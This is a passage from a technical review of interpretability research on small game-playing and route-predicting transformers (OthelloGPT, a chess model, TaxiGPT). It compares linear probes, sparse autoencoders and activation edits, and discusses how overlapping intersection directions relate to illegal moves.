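$$d_t = \|h_t - h_{t-1}\|_2, \qquad g_t = -\frac{d_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the step length at move $t$ in legal games, so $g_t$ is high when the step is unusually short. The detector compares the average over four moves starting at $t$ with the average over the four moves before it:

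$$S_t = \sqrt{\tfrac{4}{2}}\left(\frac14\sum_{i=0}^{3} g_{t+i} - \frac14\sum_{i=1}^{4} g_{t-i}\right).$$

When Cao and colleagues measured the steps between raw activations, the AUROC for illegal moves was about 0.68. They then measured the steps between lists of SAE feature values. They compared eight types of SAE with similar numbers of active features, and the best, a Gated SAE, reached about 0.75. They chose it using the same 500 games they used to compute the score, so 0.75 may be slightly too high.

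The detector is better than chance but not yet practical. With raw activations, at the chosen threshold, it catches 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flags 32% of legal ones. If one move in 100 were illegal, only about 2% of the flagged moves would be illegal. SAEs improve the detector, so their features can be useful without matching squares, but a probe trained with the right labels does much better.

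### When the two methods disagree

An SAE can suggest a label that nobody had thought of, as it did for the taxi network's compass. But its features come without names, so researchers still need labels to interpret them. Karvonen and colleagues used the true boards to work out what their SAE features indicated, and Zhang used a list of facts about the game. Once an SAE has suggested a property, researchers can fit a probe to check it on new games.

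If a probe reads a square accurately but no SAE feature matches that square, the square's state is still available to later layers. The mismatch doesn't show that the probe's direction is a mixture of several true features. In the example with perpendicular directions for every square, the SAE learns features for groups of squares only because they give a lower training loss.

But the mismatch doesn't show that the network stores squares separately either. Suppose it stores pairs of squares, with a separate direction for each of the 288 combinations of states. These fit easily into 512 dimensions. A probe for "C3 is mine" can add up the readings for the three combinations in which C3 is mine, and it will be right every time. An SAE trained on this network might return the pairs. Researchers could therefore see a perfect probe and an SAE full of groups whether the network stores squares separately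 or in pairs. To tell which units it uses, they would have to change the activations and watch the network's moves.

Agreement between the methods is stronger evidence. In the maze network nicknamed Terry, single SAE features identify connections almost perfectly, although the SAE was never given a list of connections, so the researchers' labels probably didn't create the structure. Interference is still possible, because an SAE learns from the same kind of data as a probe and can pick up the same correlations between features.

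Othello is also a hard test for SAEs, which are designed for sparse features, because the features for its squares aren't sparse and the network has more than enough dimensions to represent the board. A poor match with Othello squares is therefore weak evidence of how well SAEs would separate thousands of rarely active features, such as a taxi's possible intersections.

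## Editing the activations to test a reading

A probe can read a property that the rest of the network doesn't use. To find out whether later layers use it, researchers keep the input moves the same, change an activation partway through a run, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the network uses the direction that a probe reads as "D5 is mine", pushing the activation along that direction should make the network predict the moves that are legal when D5 is mine.

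### A flip on D5

After the moves C5, C6 and D6, it is White's turn. White has discs on C6 and E4, and Black has discs on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5. White has two legal moves. Suppose a researcher edits D5 from "yours" to "mine", so that it counts as a white disc.

| White's move | Discs enclosed on the true board | Discs enclosed on the edited board |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | C5, D4 | C5, D4 |
| E6 | D6, E5 | D6, E5 |
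| B5 | none | C5 |
| D3 | none | D4 |
| D7 | none | D6 |
| F5 | none | E5 |

Before the edit, the network should give C4 and E6 a probability of about one half each. After the edit, all six moves should get about one sixth each. An edit that merely disturbed the activation would be very unlikely to raise the probabilities of just these four extra squares.

No legal game leads to the edited board. White must have played C6 as the second move, and Black's next move, whether C5 or D6, turns D5 black. This board can't have appeared in training, so the network could only get the new moves right by applying something general about how discs make moves legal.

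### Gradient steps and single vectors

Li and colleagues made the first edits of this kind with their two-layer probe, which has no single direction for a square. They kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activation, in several steps of the form

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy between the probe's output and the desired board, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

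The researchers edited the activation at the latest move after layer 4, ran the next layer, edited the result, and repeated this up to layer 8. A single edit may not last, because later layers also take in information from earlier tokens, which still fit the old board. In one example, a flip on C4 disappeared one layer later and persisted only when they repeated the edit in later layers. Starting too early also caused problems, because the first layers don't yet represent the board reliably.

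Li and colleagues tested 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. For an altered board with $N$ legal moves, they took the network's $N$ highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves on that list plus the legal moves missing from it. The average was 0.12 errors for reachable boards and 0.06 for unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without editing the activations.

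Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at least 94% of the boards had no errors. The measure is lenient in one respect, because it checks only the ranking, so a newly legal move can count as correct even if its probability is well below that of the other legal moves.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with one addition per layer. To change a square to "mine", they added a multiple of the linear probe's direction for it:

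$$x' = x + \alpha\,w_{s,\text{mine}}.$$

Gradient steps can change each activation differently, whereas this method uses the same direction for a square in every game. If it works, that is better evidence that the direction has a consistent effect. The table gives the average number of errors, measured as before.

| Edit | No edit | Gradient steps | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
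| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Repeat the experiment after move 30 | 1.988 | not reported | 0.112 |
| Subtract the "newly flipped" direction | 1.686 | not reported | 0.486 |

The erasing result is striking because a square never becomes empty again once someone has played on it, so the edited activation contradicts the list of moves. The network still almost always ranks the right moves for the edited board highest. The third row also helps with the earlier puzzle that, late in the game, the network often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board. The board must still affect the final prediction, or these edits would fail.

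The last row is harder to interpret. Nanda and colleagues picked a disc that the latest move had flipped, subtracted its "newly flipped" direction, and compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal if the disc hadn't flipped. The subtraction removed about 71% of the errors. But the "newly flipped" direction overlaps with the "yours" direction, so subtracting it also pushes the activation away from "yours". That overlap could explain part of the effect even if later layers never use flips separately.

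### Edits at a single layer

Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time to find out where the network uses the board. They chose two possible next moves from a given position. They ran the network on the second move but changed the activation at one layer to match the board that the first move would have produced. To make this change, they fitted an approximate inverse of the linear probe, which maps board readings back to activations.

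If the edit works, the network's next-move scores should resemble those it gives after the first move. Hazineh and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores, with and without the edit, averaged over 50 games. The edits raised the similarity most in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no apparent effect in the last two layers, even though linear probes read the board almost perfectly there. A four-layer network with one attention head gave similar results to the eight-layer network, but the one-layer network did not.

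The failure in the last layers is not very surprising, because after the eighth layer no attention head or MLP block remains that could work out new legal moves from a new board. Li and colleagues give the same reason for starting their edits earlier. Hazineh and colleagues also suggest that the network may rely on simpler statistics late in the game. The result from Nanda and colleagues after move 30 is evidence that these statistics are not the full explanation. They edited several layers, and the rest of the network may too easily undo a change to just one.

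In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) overwrote the whole activation. Baldwin took the readings that a probe would give for a board from a different game, multiplied them by the pseudo-inverse of the probe's matrix, and replaced the original activation with the result. This discards anything in the activation that the board readings don't determine. In about 28,000 tests, the network put the least probability on illegal moves when the replacement came after layer 4 or 5, although the probes were most accurate at layer 6.

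The new predictions were imperfect, but in Baldwin's example they still clearly separated legal from illegal moves. So the board readings at those layers must contain much of the information the rest of the network needs to predict a legal move.

### Removing a chess piece

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, compared edits based on linear probes and SAEs in a 12-layer chess network. Their notation gives the start and end square of each move as separate tokens. They found the square that the network ranked highest as its next token, and tried to remove the piece standing there by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece and square. The score is the total probability on tokens that are legal once the piece is gone:

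$$P_{\text{legal}} = \sum_{v\,\in\,\text{legal tokens}} p(v).$$

Davis and colleagues report a success rate of 88% for linear-probe edits and 41% for SAE-based edits. These figures are averages of $P_{\text{legal}}$, not the share of edits that worked. With no edit, the network already puts 41.0% of its probability on tokens that remain legal, because it spreads some probability over moves by other pieces. On real boards, it puts 99.7% on legal tokens. The linear edits, at 88.8%, close about 81% of the gap between those two figures, and the SAE edits close almost none of it.

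Random vectors of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe's directions. The direction of the edit clearly matters, but it is less clear that the edit changes the network's representation of the board. An edit that only lowered the score of the square in question would also get a high $P_{\text{legal}}$, since the remaining moves are mostly legal. The Othello tests are stricter because the network has to predict moves that were illegal before the edit.

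One example from the same paper avoids this problem. After 1.e4 d5, the network gives 75.8% of its probability to moving the e4 pawn, which can capture on d5. Davis and colleagues edited only black pawns, moving one from d5 back to d7 and another from e7 to e5, where it blocks the white pawn. The network then gave almost no probability to moving the e4 pawn and 76% to moving the d2 pawn. They hadn't edited e4, so the change must have come through the black pawns.

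Davis and colleagues used SAEs in two ways. They fitted a linear probe to the SAE's feature values and converted its weights back into a direction in the network, and they took differences between average feature values. Neither method improved usefully on the 41.0% baseline. The SAE-based probes were also much worse at reading the board, so the difference between reading and editing doesn't fully explain their poor edits. Davis and colleagues think the SAEs combined unrelated parts of the position because that made reconstruction easier, much like the groups of squares that a sparsity penalty favours in Othello.

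### Moving a taxi

An edit to TaxiGPT should make the network continue the route from a different intersection. Beckmann and colleagues call this teleportation. They chose two intersections, $X$ and $T$, that are both one move from the destination but require different moves to reach it. The input takes the taxi to $X$. At the last token, after layer 11, they subtracted the difference-of-means direction for $X$ and added the one for $T$:

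$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X.$$

The edit succeeds if the network's top choice, out of the eight compass moves and the end token, is the move that leads from $T$ to the destination.

| Edit, on 200 scenes | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Directions of random intersections | 8.0% |
| Directions from fitted probes, best layer | at most 59.0% |
| Difference-of-means directions | 93.0% |

The design almost guarantees the 0.0%, since a network that knows the taxi is at $X$ should choose the other move. The 8.0% is a more useful comparison because it shows that moving the taxi to an arbitrary place rarely produces the right answer. Beckmann and colleagues chose the strength of 1.5 on these same 200 scenes, which could make the 93.0% slightly too high. But they also ran the edit on all 24,877 suitable scenes. For 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections they could test, it worked in more than half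 the scenes. The average probability of the correct move rose from 10.0% to 56.9%.

They used another edit to test whether the network combines a position and a move correctly. They replaced most of the input's activations with averages, so that no particular route was present, added the direction for one intersection, and gave the network a move. Then they checked which of the 4,516 intersection directions had grown most at the next token. The direction for the correct next intersection had grown most for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. The network therefore uses the added position to compute the next position as well as to choose a move.

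### Why good readings can make poor edits

Fitted probes read the taxi's intersection almost as accurately as the nearest-mean method, but edits along their directions were far less effective in the teleportation test. Beckmann and colleagues scaled the two kinds of edit differently, so some of the gap may come from a difference in edit strength, but there is also another reason to expect a gap.

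A writing direction has to reproduce the change that the feature itself makes, because later layers may read the activation along many directions. A reading direction may not do this, since it only has to separate cases. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the feature adds (2, 0) to the activation, and the best probe reads along (1, −1) to cancel the background. A researcher who adds (1, −1) to switch the feature on therefore makes a different change from the one the feature makes.

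| Direction that a later layer reads | Change made by the real feature | Change made by adding (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |

The probe's reading changes by exactly the right amount, so checking the edit with the same probe would not reveal its errors. A layer that reads along (1, 0) receives only half the change it should, and one that reads the second coordinate receives a change that the feature never makes. Doubling the edit corrects the middle row but makes the other two worse. Editing by the difference of means, which is (2, 0) here, gives the correct change in all three rows.

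The unpenalised probe that Emneby and colleagues tested is an extreme case, since most of its weight lay along a direction that hardly affects the output. In the more favourable case of Othello, edits along the probe's directions worked well. This may be because the network has enough dimensions to keep the squares fairly separate, so a fitted probe has less overlap between them to cancel.

### Side effects and large edits

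Adding $\alpha u$ to an activation changes the reading along any direction $w$ by $\alpha\,w\cdot u$, so an edit also changes any feature whose reading direction overlaps with $u$. In one of Baldwin's tests, flipping A1 from white to black should not have changed the legal moves. But the directions for A1 and B2 overlapped, so the edit also turned B2 black, and the network gave a low probability to B4, which should have stayed legal. Baldwin couldn't tell whether the network's own directions overlapped or the probe had picked up a correlation between the two squares in the training games.

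The Othello error counts don't measure side effects that leave the ranking of moves unchanged. Li and colleagues tried to reduce side effects by penalizing changes to the other 63 squares, but this did not clearly help. With edits starting at layer 5, the average error was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, depending on the penalty's strength.

Baldwin found a more serious case by training a network on games in which each player favoured one corner of the board. A linear probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy, but a probe on a network trained on ordinary games reached 93%, because the positions of the discs reveal much about the preference. Edits sometimes changed the network's first choice, but it still ranked the old corner's move above the other legal ones, and Baldwin never completely reversed the preference. The edits also immediately changed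 the board readings. The superposition objection predicts trouble when features are correlated, as the players' preferences and the disc positions were throughout training.

A stronger edit can work less well. In the taxi test, raising both strengths from 1.5 to 3 reduced success from 93.0% to 83.0%. Subtracting the old intersection at strength 3 while adding the new one at strength 1 reduced it to 49.0%. Davis and colleagues found that edits ten times their chosen size made the chess network produce nonsense. Edits that large push the activations far from any that occur in normal play, so an edit may fail only because it was too large. An edit that is too small, or made at the wrong layer, can also fail even if the network uses the feature.

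A successful edit shows that the direction influences the output, but not that it carries only one feature. Suppose a researcher adds $v_1 + 0.6v_2$ and scores only the moves that depend on feature 1. The edit can get a perfect score while also switching on much of feature 2. Chawla and colleagues' edits across games are a real example, since directions with a cosine of only 0.67 worked almost equally well.

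An editing test is more demanding if it also checks that behavior the edit shouldn't affect stays the same. Beckmann and colleagues removed TaxiGPT's compass, the plane that encodes the bearing to the destination, and had the network generate whole rides. For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that reached the goal fell from 94% to 23%, while 99.5% of moves remained legal. Removing a random plane left the share at 94%. The network evidently needs the compass to reach distant goals, but hardly at all to follow the streets.

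## When interference causes illegal moves: TaxiGPT

TaxiGPT's top choice is a legal move more than 99% of the time, but Vafa and colleagues concluded from three tests of their networks' behaviour that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". Beckmann and colleagues repeated all three tests on the large random-walk network while reading its activations, and they trace the failures to interference between the overlapping directions that represent intersections.

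### Three tests of behaviour

For the first test, Vafa and colleagues had the network generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination, then built a street map from the routes. Their algorithm places the intersections at their true locations and adds real streets while a route is valid. When a route makes a move that no real street allows, the algorithm draws a false street, choosing the endpoint that lets the route continue longest. It also limits how long a street can be and how many can leave an intersection. The resulting map still had many false streets. Some were labeled "northwest" but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers.

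About 20% of the routes were invalid. To check whether occasional transcription errors could produce such a map, Vafa and colleagues took valid routes, changed the label of a random move in 20% of them, and ran the algorithm again. The new map was much closer to the real one, so they ruled out the explanation that the network has the right map but makes a few transcription errors.

This control leaves out errors in tracking the taxi's location. When only one label in a valid route is wrong, a single short false street is often enough to make the rest of the route fit. But suppose a network has a perfect map and, partway through a route, misplaces the taxi by eight blocks. Its next moves fit the streets around the wrong location, so the algorithm has to draw a false street across those eight blocks, or several shorter ones. A network with an accurate map could therefore also produce impossible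 streets if it tracks location poorly.

In the second test, Vafa and colleagues forced detours. At each move, with a set probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal move it ranked lowest, always leaving some way to reach the destination in time. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Training data | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
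| Shortest paths | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

The shortest-path networks fail after very few detours, but the random-walk network does well until most of its moves are forced, which would be surprising if its map were useless.

The third test, compression, compares two routes of the same length that end at the same intersection and have the same destination, so the same continuations are legal after both. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after the first route. A pair passed only if the network gave every token in those continuations a probability above 1% after the second route. The random-walk network passed 50% of pairs, the shortest-path network 10%, and the noisy-path network 5%.

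This test is strict because, if a continuation has 80 tokens, a pair can fail at any of 2,400 points. If tokens failed independently, a failure rate of one in 3,500 tokens would fail half of all pairs. Vafa and colleagues also tried a version that compares only the next token, and the random-walk network scored 100%. The network therefore predicts the same legal moves immediately after the two routes, and the differences appear later.

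The dispute is partly about what counts as recovering a map. Vafa and colleagues say a network has recovered the map if it can generate every valid sequence and no invalid ones. TaxiGPT fails by that definition, whatever its activations contain. Beckmann and colleagues ask instead whether the network has an accurate map but sometimes uses it with the wrong current location.

### How the intersections are arranged

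Beckmann and colleagues compared the difference-of-means directions of 4,516 intersections at layer 18, where class averages identify the taxi's intersection best. The residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, but 244 of them hold 90% of the variance among these directions. The average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is 48.1°. Random directions spread evenly over 244 dimensions would have their nearest neighbours at roughly 77°, so the small number of dimensions doesn't explain why the neighbours are so close.

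Legal moves explain much of the similarity between directions. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups, each with a different set of legal moves, and found that 91% of directions were closer to their own group's average than to any other's. They call this affordance packing, where an affordance is a set of moves that an intersection allows. The 91% is slightly inflated because each group's average includes the direction being tested. But the intersection with the closest direction has exactly the same legal moves 61% of the time. The most common set of legal moves covers only 9.6% of intersections, so a randomly chosen intersection would match less than 10% of the time.

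Location has a weaker effect. Among pairs of intersections with the same legal moves, the closest 20% on the map have an average cosine of 0.290, compared with 0.213 for the farthest 20%.

Some of this overlap follows from the task. An intersection's direction raises the scores of moves that are legal there and lowers the others, so two intersections with the same legal moves need to affect the output in the same way. Beckmann and colleagues probed the smaller, 384-dimensional network during training. After 3,000 steps, 96.4% of directions were closest to their own group's average, but only 21.8% of intersections could be decoded reliably. The network apparently learned which moves were legal before it learned to distinguish intersections with the same moves.

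*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a later paper by Vafa and three co-authors, criticizes such grouping. They fine-tuned networks on small datasets that gave each state a random label, then checked whether the networks' predictions were alike for identical states and different for different ones. For Othello, a transformer trained on games scored no better than an untrained one on identical boards (0.703 against 0.708, where 1 is perfect) and worse on different boards (0.624 against 0.843). Grouping boards that allow the same next moves could cause this kind of confusion.

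Beckmann and colleagues argue that grouping can also limit the damage from errors. If the network mistakes one intersection for another with the same legal moves, its next move will still be legal.

### A margin against noise

Let $v$ be the activation at layer 18 minus the average activation, and let $u_T$ be the direction of the taxi's true intersection, scaled to length 1. Beckmann and colleagues define the write as the reading along this direction,

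$$W = u_T\cdot v.$$

They measure noise as the root-mean-square reading along a fixed sample of 96 intersection directions:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{96}\sum_{n=1}^{96}(u_n\cdot v)^2}.$$

A wrong intersection $L$ whose direction has cosine $c$ with the true one also gets part of the write. If $r$ is what remains of $v$ after removing the part along $u_T$, then

$$u_L\cdot v = cW + u_L\cdot r.$$

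The wrong reading exceeds the true one only if

$$u_L\cdot r > (1-c)W.$$

In the mild errors that Beckmann and colleagues describe, the median write is 360, the median cosine is 0.65 and the median noise is 56. The write alone gives the wrong intersection $0.65 \times 360 = 234$, so noise has to supply the other 126. Only the part of $u_L$ perpendicular to $u_T$ can pick up this noise, and its length is $\sqrt{1-0.65^2} = 0.76$. Noise therefore typically contributes about 43, a third of what is needed. If the two directions were perpendicular, noise would have to supply the full 360, more than six times the median noise of 56.

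This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines medians as if they came from one activation and treats the noise as equally strong in every direction. But it explains why errors usually involve similar directions and why they become more likely as the write weakens.

### Four kinds of illegal move

In what they call the stress test, Beckmann and colleagues generated routes the same way as for the map reconstruction. The origins and destinations were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in ordinary random-walk data. The network reached its destination on 81% of the origin-destination pairs and made an illegal move on 8.5% of the rides. In the original test, 20% of routes were invalid, but many of these probably followed real streets and just didn't end at the destination.

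They sorted 1,681 illegal moves by what the activations showed just before each one. They also edited these activations and measured how much of the probability on illegal moves each edit removed. One edit removed the strongest wrong intersection, another removed all the noise in the position dimensions, and a third restored the write to 509.

| Kind of error | Share | Median write | Removing the wrong intersection | Removing the noise | Restoring the write |
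|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | 244 | −55% | −80% | −56% |
| Silent slip | 24% | not stated | not stated | −90% | not stated |
| Full corruption | 29% | 171 | −34% | −63% | −75% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | 296 | not stated | −74% | not stated |

In a fatal slip, a wrong intersection has the highest reading. Its direction is only moderately similar to the true intersection's (median cosine 0.38), and the two intersections share few legal moves. In a silent slip, the true intersection still has the highest reading, but weaker readings for other intersections together make an illegal move more likely. A researcher who looked only at the highest reading would correctly identify the taxi's location but miss the cause of the error.

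In full corruption, the strongest wrong direction hardly overlaps with the true one (median cosine 0.08). Give-up slips occur late in a ride, when the destination is still far away, a feature that promotes stopping is active, and the noise is unusually high (median 91). Most of the remaining 6.5% are moves that random sampling picked even though the network gave them almost no probability.

The margin formula helps explain the progression. With the noise held at 56, the median write and cosine give a gap of 151 for a fatal slip and 157 for full corruption. Both gaps are again about three times the typical noise contribution. With a write of 509, the same two cosines would give gaps about six and eight times that contribution. A weak write therefore lets noise close the gap to directions that would otherwise be too far away.

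Beckmann and colleagues also caused errors deliberately. In 400 well-localised states late in a ride, they pushed the activation towards a wrong intersection that already had a high reading. The network's top choice became illegal in 18%, 42% or 48% of cases, depending on the strength of the push, and all of these moves were legal at the intersection they had pushed towards. Pushing towards the true intersection caused no illegal moves, while pushing in random directions caused them in 12% of cases at the highest strength.

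### Recovery from recent positions

Most slips are harmless. In a separate sample of 1,500 stress rides, a wrong intersection had the highest reading at 1.52% of steps, and in 67.8% of those cases the true intersection had the highest reading again within five moves. In a typical slip of this kind, the wrong intersection has the same legal moves as the true one, so the ride can continue normally in the meantime.

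The network recovers mostly by using positions it stored at earlier tokens, though it could in principle recompute the taxi's location from the origin and the full list of moves. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, removing the earlier positions from the stored activations reduced the accuracy of the current reading from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping the last six restored it to 91.7%, and keeping the last twenty to 99.2%. Removing the same number of random dimensions made no difference.

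After a slip, the network needs more of this history. Beckmann and colleagues took 400 states in which the network had just slipped and was about to recover, and matched each to a state without a slip at the same point in a ride. When they kept only the last three positions, the next reading was right in 43.5% of cases after a slip and 74% of the matched cases. This difference makes sense because one of the three positions was wrong after a slip.

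### Where the write weakens

The write is normally weaker when the destination is farther away and stronger later in the ride. It is also weaker when many other directions lie close to the true one and when the route so far has been unusual. If the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go, the write weakens sharply. Only 0.1% of states in ordinary rides meet both conditions. In the stress test, 5.4% of states do, and they account for 57.4% of the illegal moves, so an illegal move is about 24 times as likely in one of these states as in any other.

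Beckmann and colleagues kept 800 partial routes fixed and changed only the destination token, from a nearby destination to a distant one. This weakened the write in 86.5% of cases. They suspect the network learned this adjustment, but they don't know what purpose it serves.

Forced detours lead to the same difficult states, because repeated forcing keeps the taxi far from its destination as the number of moves grows and produces routes that would be very unlikely in training. A single forced move does not weaken the write more than a move the network chose itself. Full corruption accounts for 49% of illegal moves in the detour test and 29% in the stress test.

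The compression test depends heavily on the continuations. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, they could read the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. They then kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination.

| Moves to the destination | Median continuation length | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Pairs that pass |
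|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 98.3% |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 81.7% |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 40.0% |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 16.7% |

Longer continuations give a pair more chances to fail, but length doesn't explain the whole decline, because the pass rate falls by more than half between the last two rows, where the continuations are equally long. A high pass rate can also be misleading, since a pair can pass when the network produces the same illegal continuations after both routes. Early in training, the smaller network passed 40.4% of pairs, although only 1.8% of its stress rides stayed on the streets.

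### Reinforcing the true position

If the network has a good map but loses track of the taxi's location, supplying the correct location should help. Beckmann and colleagues worked out the taxi's true location after each move and added that intersection's difference-of-means direction to the activation at layer 11.

| Test | Normal run | With the true position added | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
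| Stress rides that stay on the streets | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Detour rides that reach the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Pairs that pass the compression test | 52.4% | 69.1% | 35% |

The improvement is hard to explain if the network represents the streets incorrectly, since the edit supplies only a location, not the moves ahead. But most failures in the second and third tests remain. Some detour rides fail because the network stops in the wrong place, which happened on 10.7% of rides in a larger run, and a correct location may not prevent that. The edit may also be too weak to correct the worst errors, since it acts at one layer with a fixed strength.

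The repair doesn't show that overlap between the intersection directions caused the network to lose track of its position. Adding the true position should help against any disturbance that makes the position hard to read, including one that would occur even if all the directions were perpendicular.

### How much is due to overlap

Only fatal and silent slips clearly depend on overlap between the true direction and others, or on several wrong intersections being active at once. They make up 49% of illegal moves in the stress test, 42% in the detour test and 47% in the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues describe full corruption as having left the superposition regime. The weak write comes first in all of these cases, and crowding among the directions is only one of several factors associated with it.

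The readings can also make interference look more widespread than it is. Even when the network has the right location and there is no noise, a write of 509 produces a reading of 340 at a wrong intersection whose cosine with the true one is 0.668, the average for nearest neighbours. Plots where the true and wrong readings rise together are therefore not evidence of confusion, as Beckmann and colleagues acknowledge.

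The noise measure may have the same problem, because its description doesn't mention removing the write first. The spread of the directions implies a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.1 between them, so a write of 440 would produce a noise reading of about 44 by itself. In the compression test, routes with writes near that level had measured noise of about 51. The write's contribution can't explain the failures, because the noise rises in them while the write falls. The repairs also avoid the problem, because the edit that removes noise leaves the write unchanged and still eliminates most of the probability on illegal moves. In the detour test, random edits of the same size eliminated at most 9%.

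The rule for silent slips is easy to satisfy by chance. It requires the illegal move to be legal at one or more of the 12 wrong intersections with the highest readings. The move is legal at a single random intersection in 32% of these cases, so it would be legal at one or more of 12 independent ones 99% of the time. It is legal at the wrong intersection with the highest reading in 55% of cases, which is better evidence. The 90% reduction after removing the noise is stronger evidence than either.

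Beckmann and colleagues checked whether the noise might be information they had failed to identify. In clean states, readings for intersections one to three moves away were only 25% stronger than those for the rest of the map. Before illegal moves, they were 15% stronger. Averaging the remainder of the activation over 24 visits to the same intersection reduced its length to 30% of that for a single visit, compared with 21% for pure random noise. They estimate that a fixed pattern for each intersection accounts for about 4% of the remainder's squared length. The rest varies from visit to visit but could still contain useful information about the route or destination.

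The geometry could also arise because the network has no separate feature for each intersection. The 244 dimensions might hold a smaller set of shared features, such as location and each legal move, that together identify the intersection. The 4,516 averages would then overlap because they share some of these features. This would not be superposition as Stevinson and colleagues define it, because they require more features than dimensions. Prieto and colleagues use a broader definition and argue that even principal component analysis, which compresses correlated data into its main directions of variation, can count as superposition.

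Noise could cause illegal moves whether the network stores intersections separately or builds them from shared features. In the first case, noise activates the wrong intersection. In the second, it changes some of the features, and the result may look most like another intersection. Edits that add an intersection's whole average can't distinguish these cases because they change all its parts together. Researchers could instead try to give an activation the location of one intersection and the legal moves of another. If the code is built from shared features, they should be able to change the two independently.

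The other random-walk networks give a reason to doubt that crowding is the main problem. Two of them come from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. One learned only to predict the next token. The other, NextLat, was also trained so that a small auxiliary network could predict the transformer's next final-layer activation from the current one and the next token. This encourages the activation to contain everything needed to continue the route.

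| Network | Dimensions holding 90% of the variance | Average angle to nearest neighbour | Steps with a slip | Stress rides on the streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 dimensions, next token | 244 | 48.1° | 1.52% | 91.5% |
| 384 dimensions, next token | 210 | 47.1° | 0.56% | 96.7% |
| 384 dimensions, NextLat | 183 | 42.2° | 0.24% | 97.3% |

The network with the most crowded directions makes illegal moves least often. Beckmann and colleagues write that better networks have less superposed features. This holds between their random-walk networks and those trained on shortest paths, but the order reverses among the three networks in the table. The smaller networks were trained on about six times as many tokens, so width and crowding are not the only differences. Writing features reliably and with little noise can evidently make up for smaller angles between directions, as the margin $(1-c)W$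 would suggest.

This account of the failures rests on a single preprint from September 2026, and the detailed work on illegal moves covers one network. Beckmann and colleagues also had to choose the boundaries between kinds of error. For example, they separate fatal slips from full corruption at a cosine of 0.2, and a different cut-off would change the share of illegal moves attributed to overlap.
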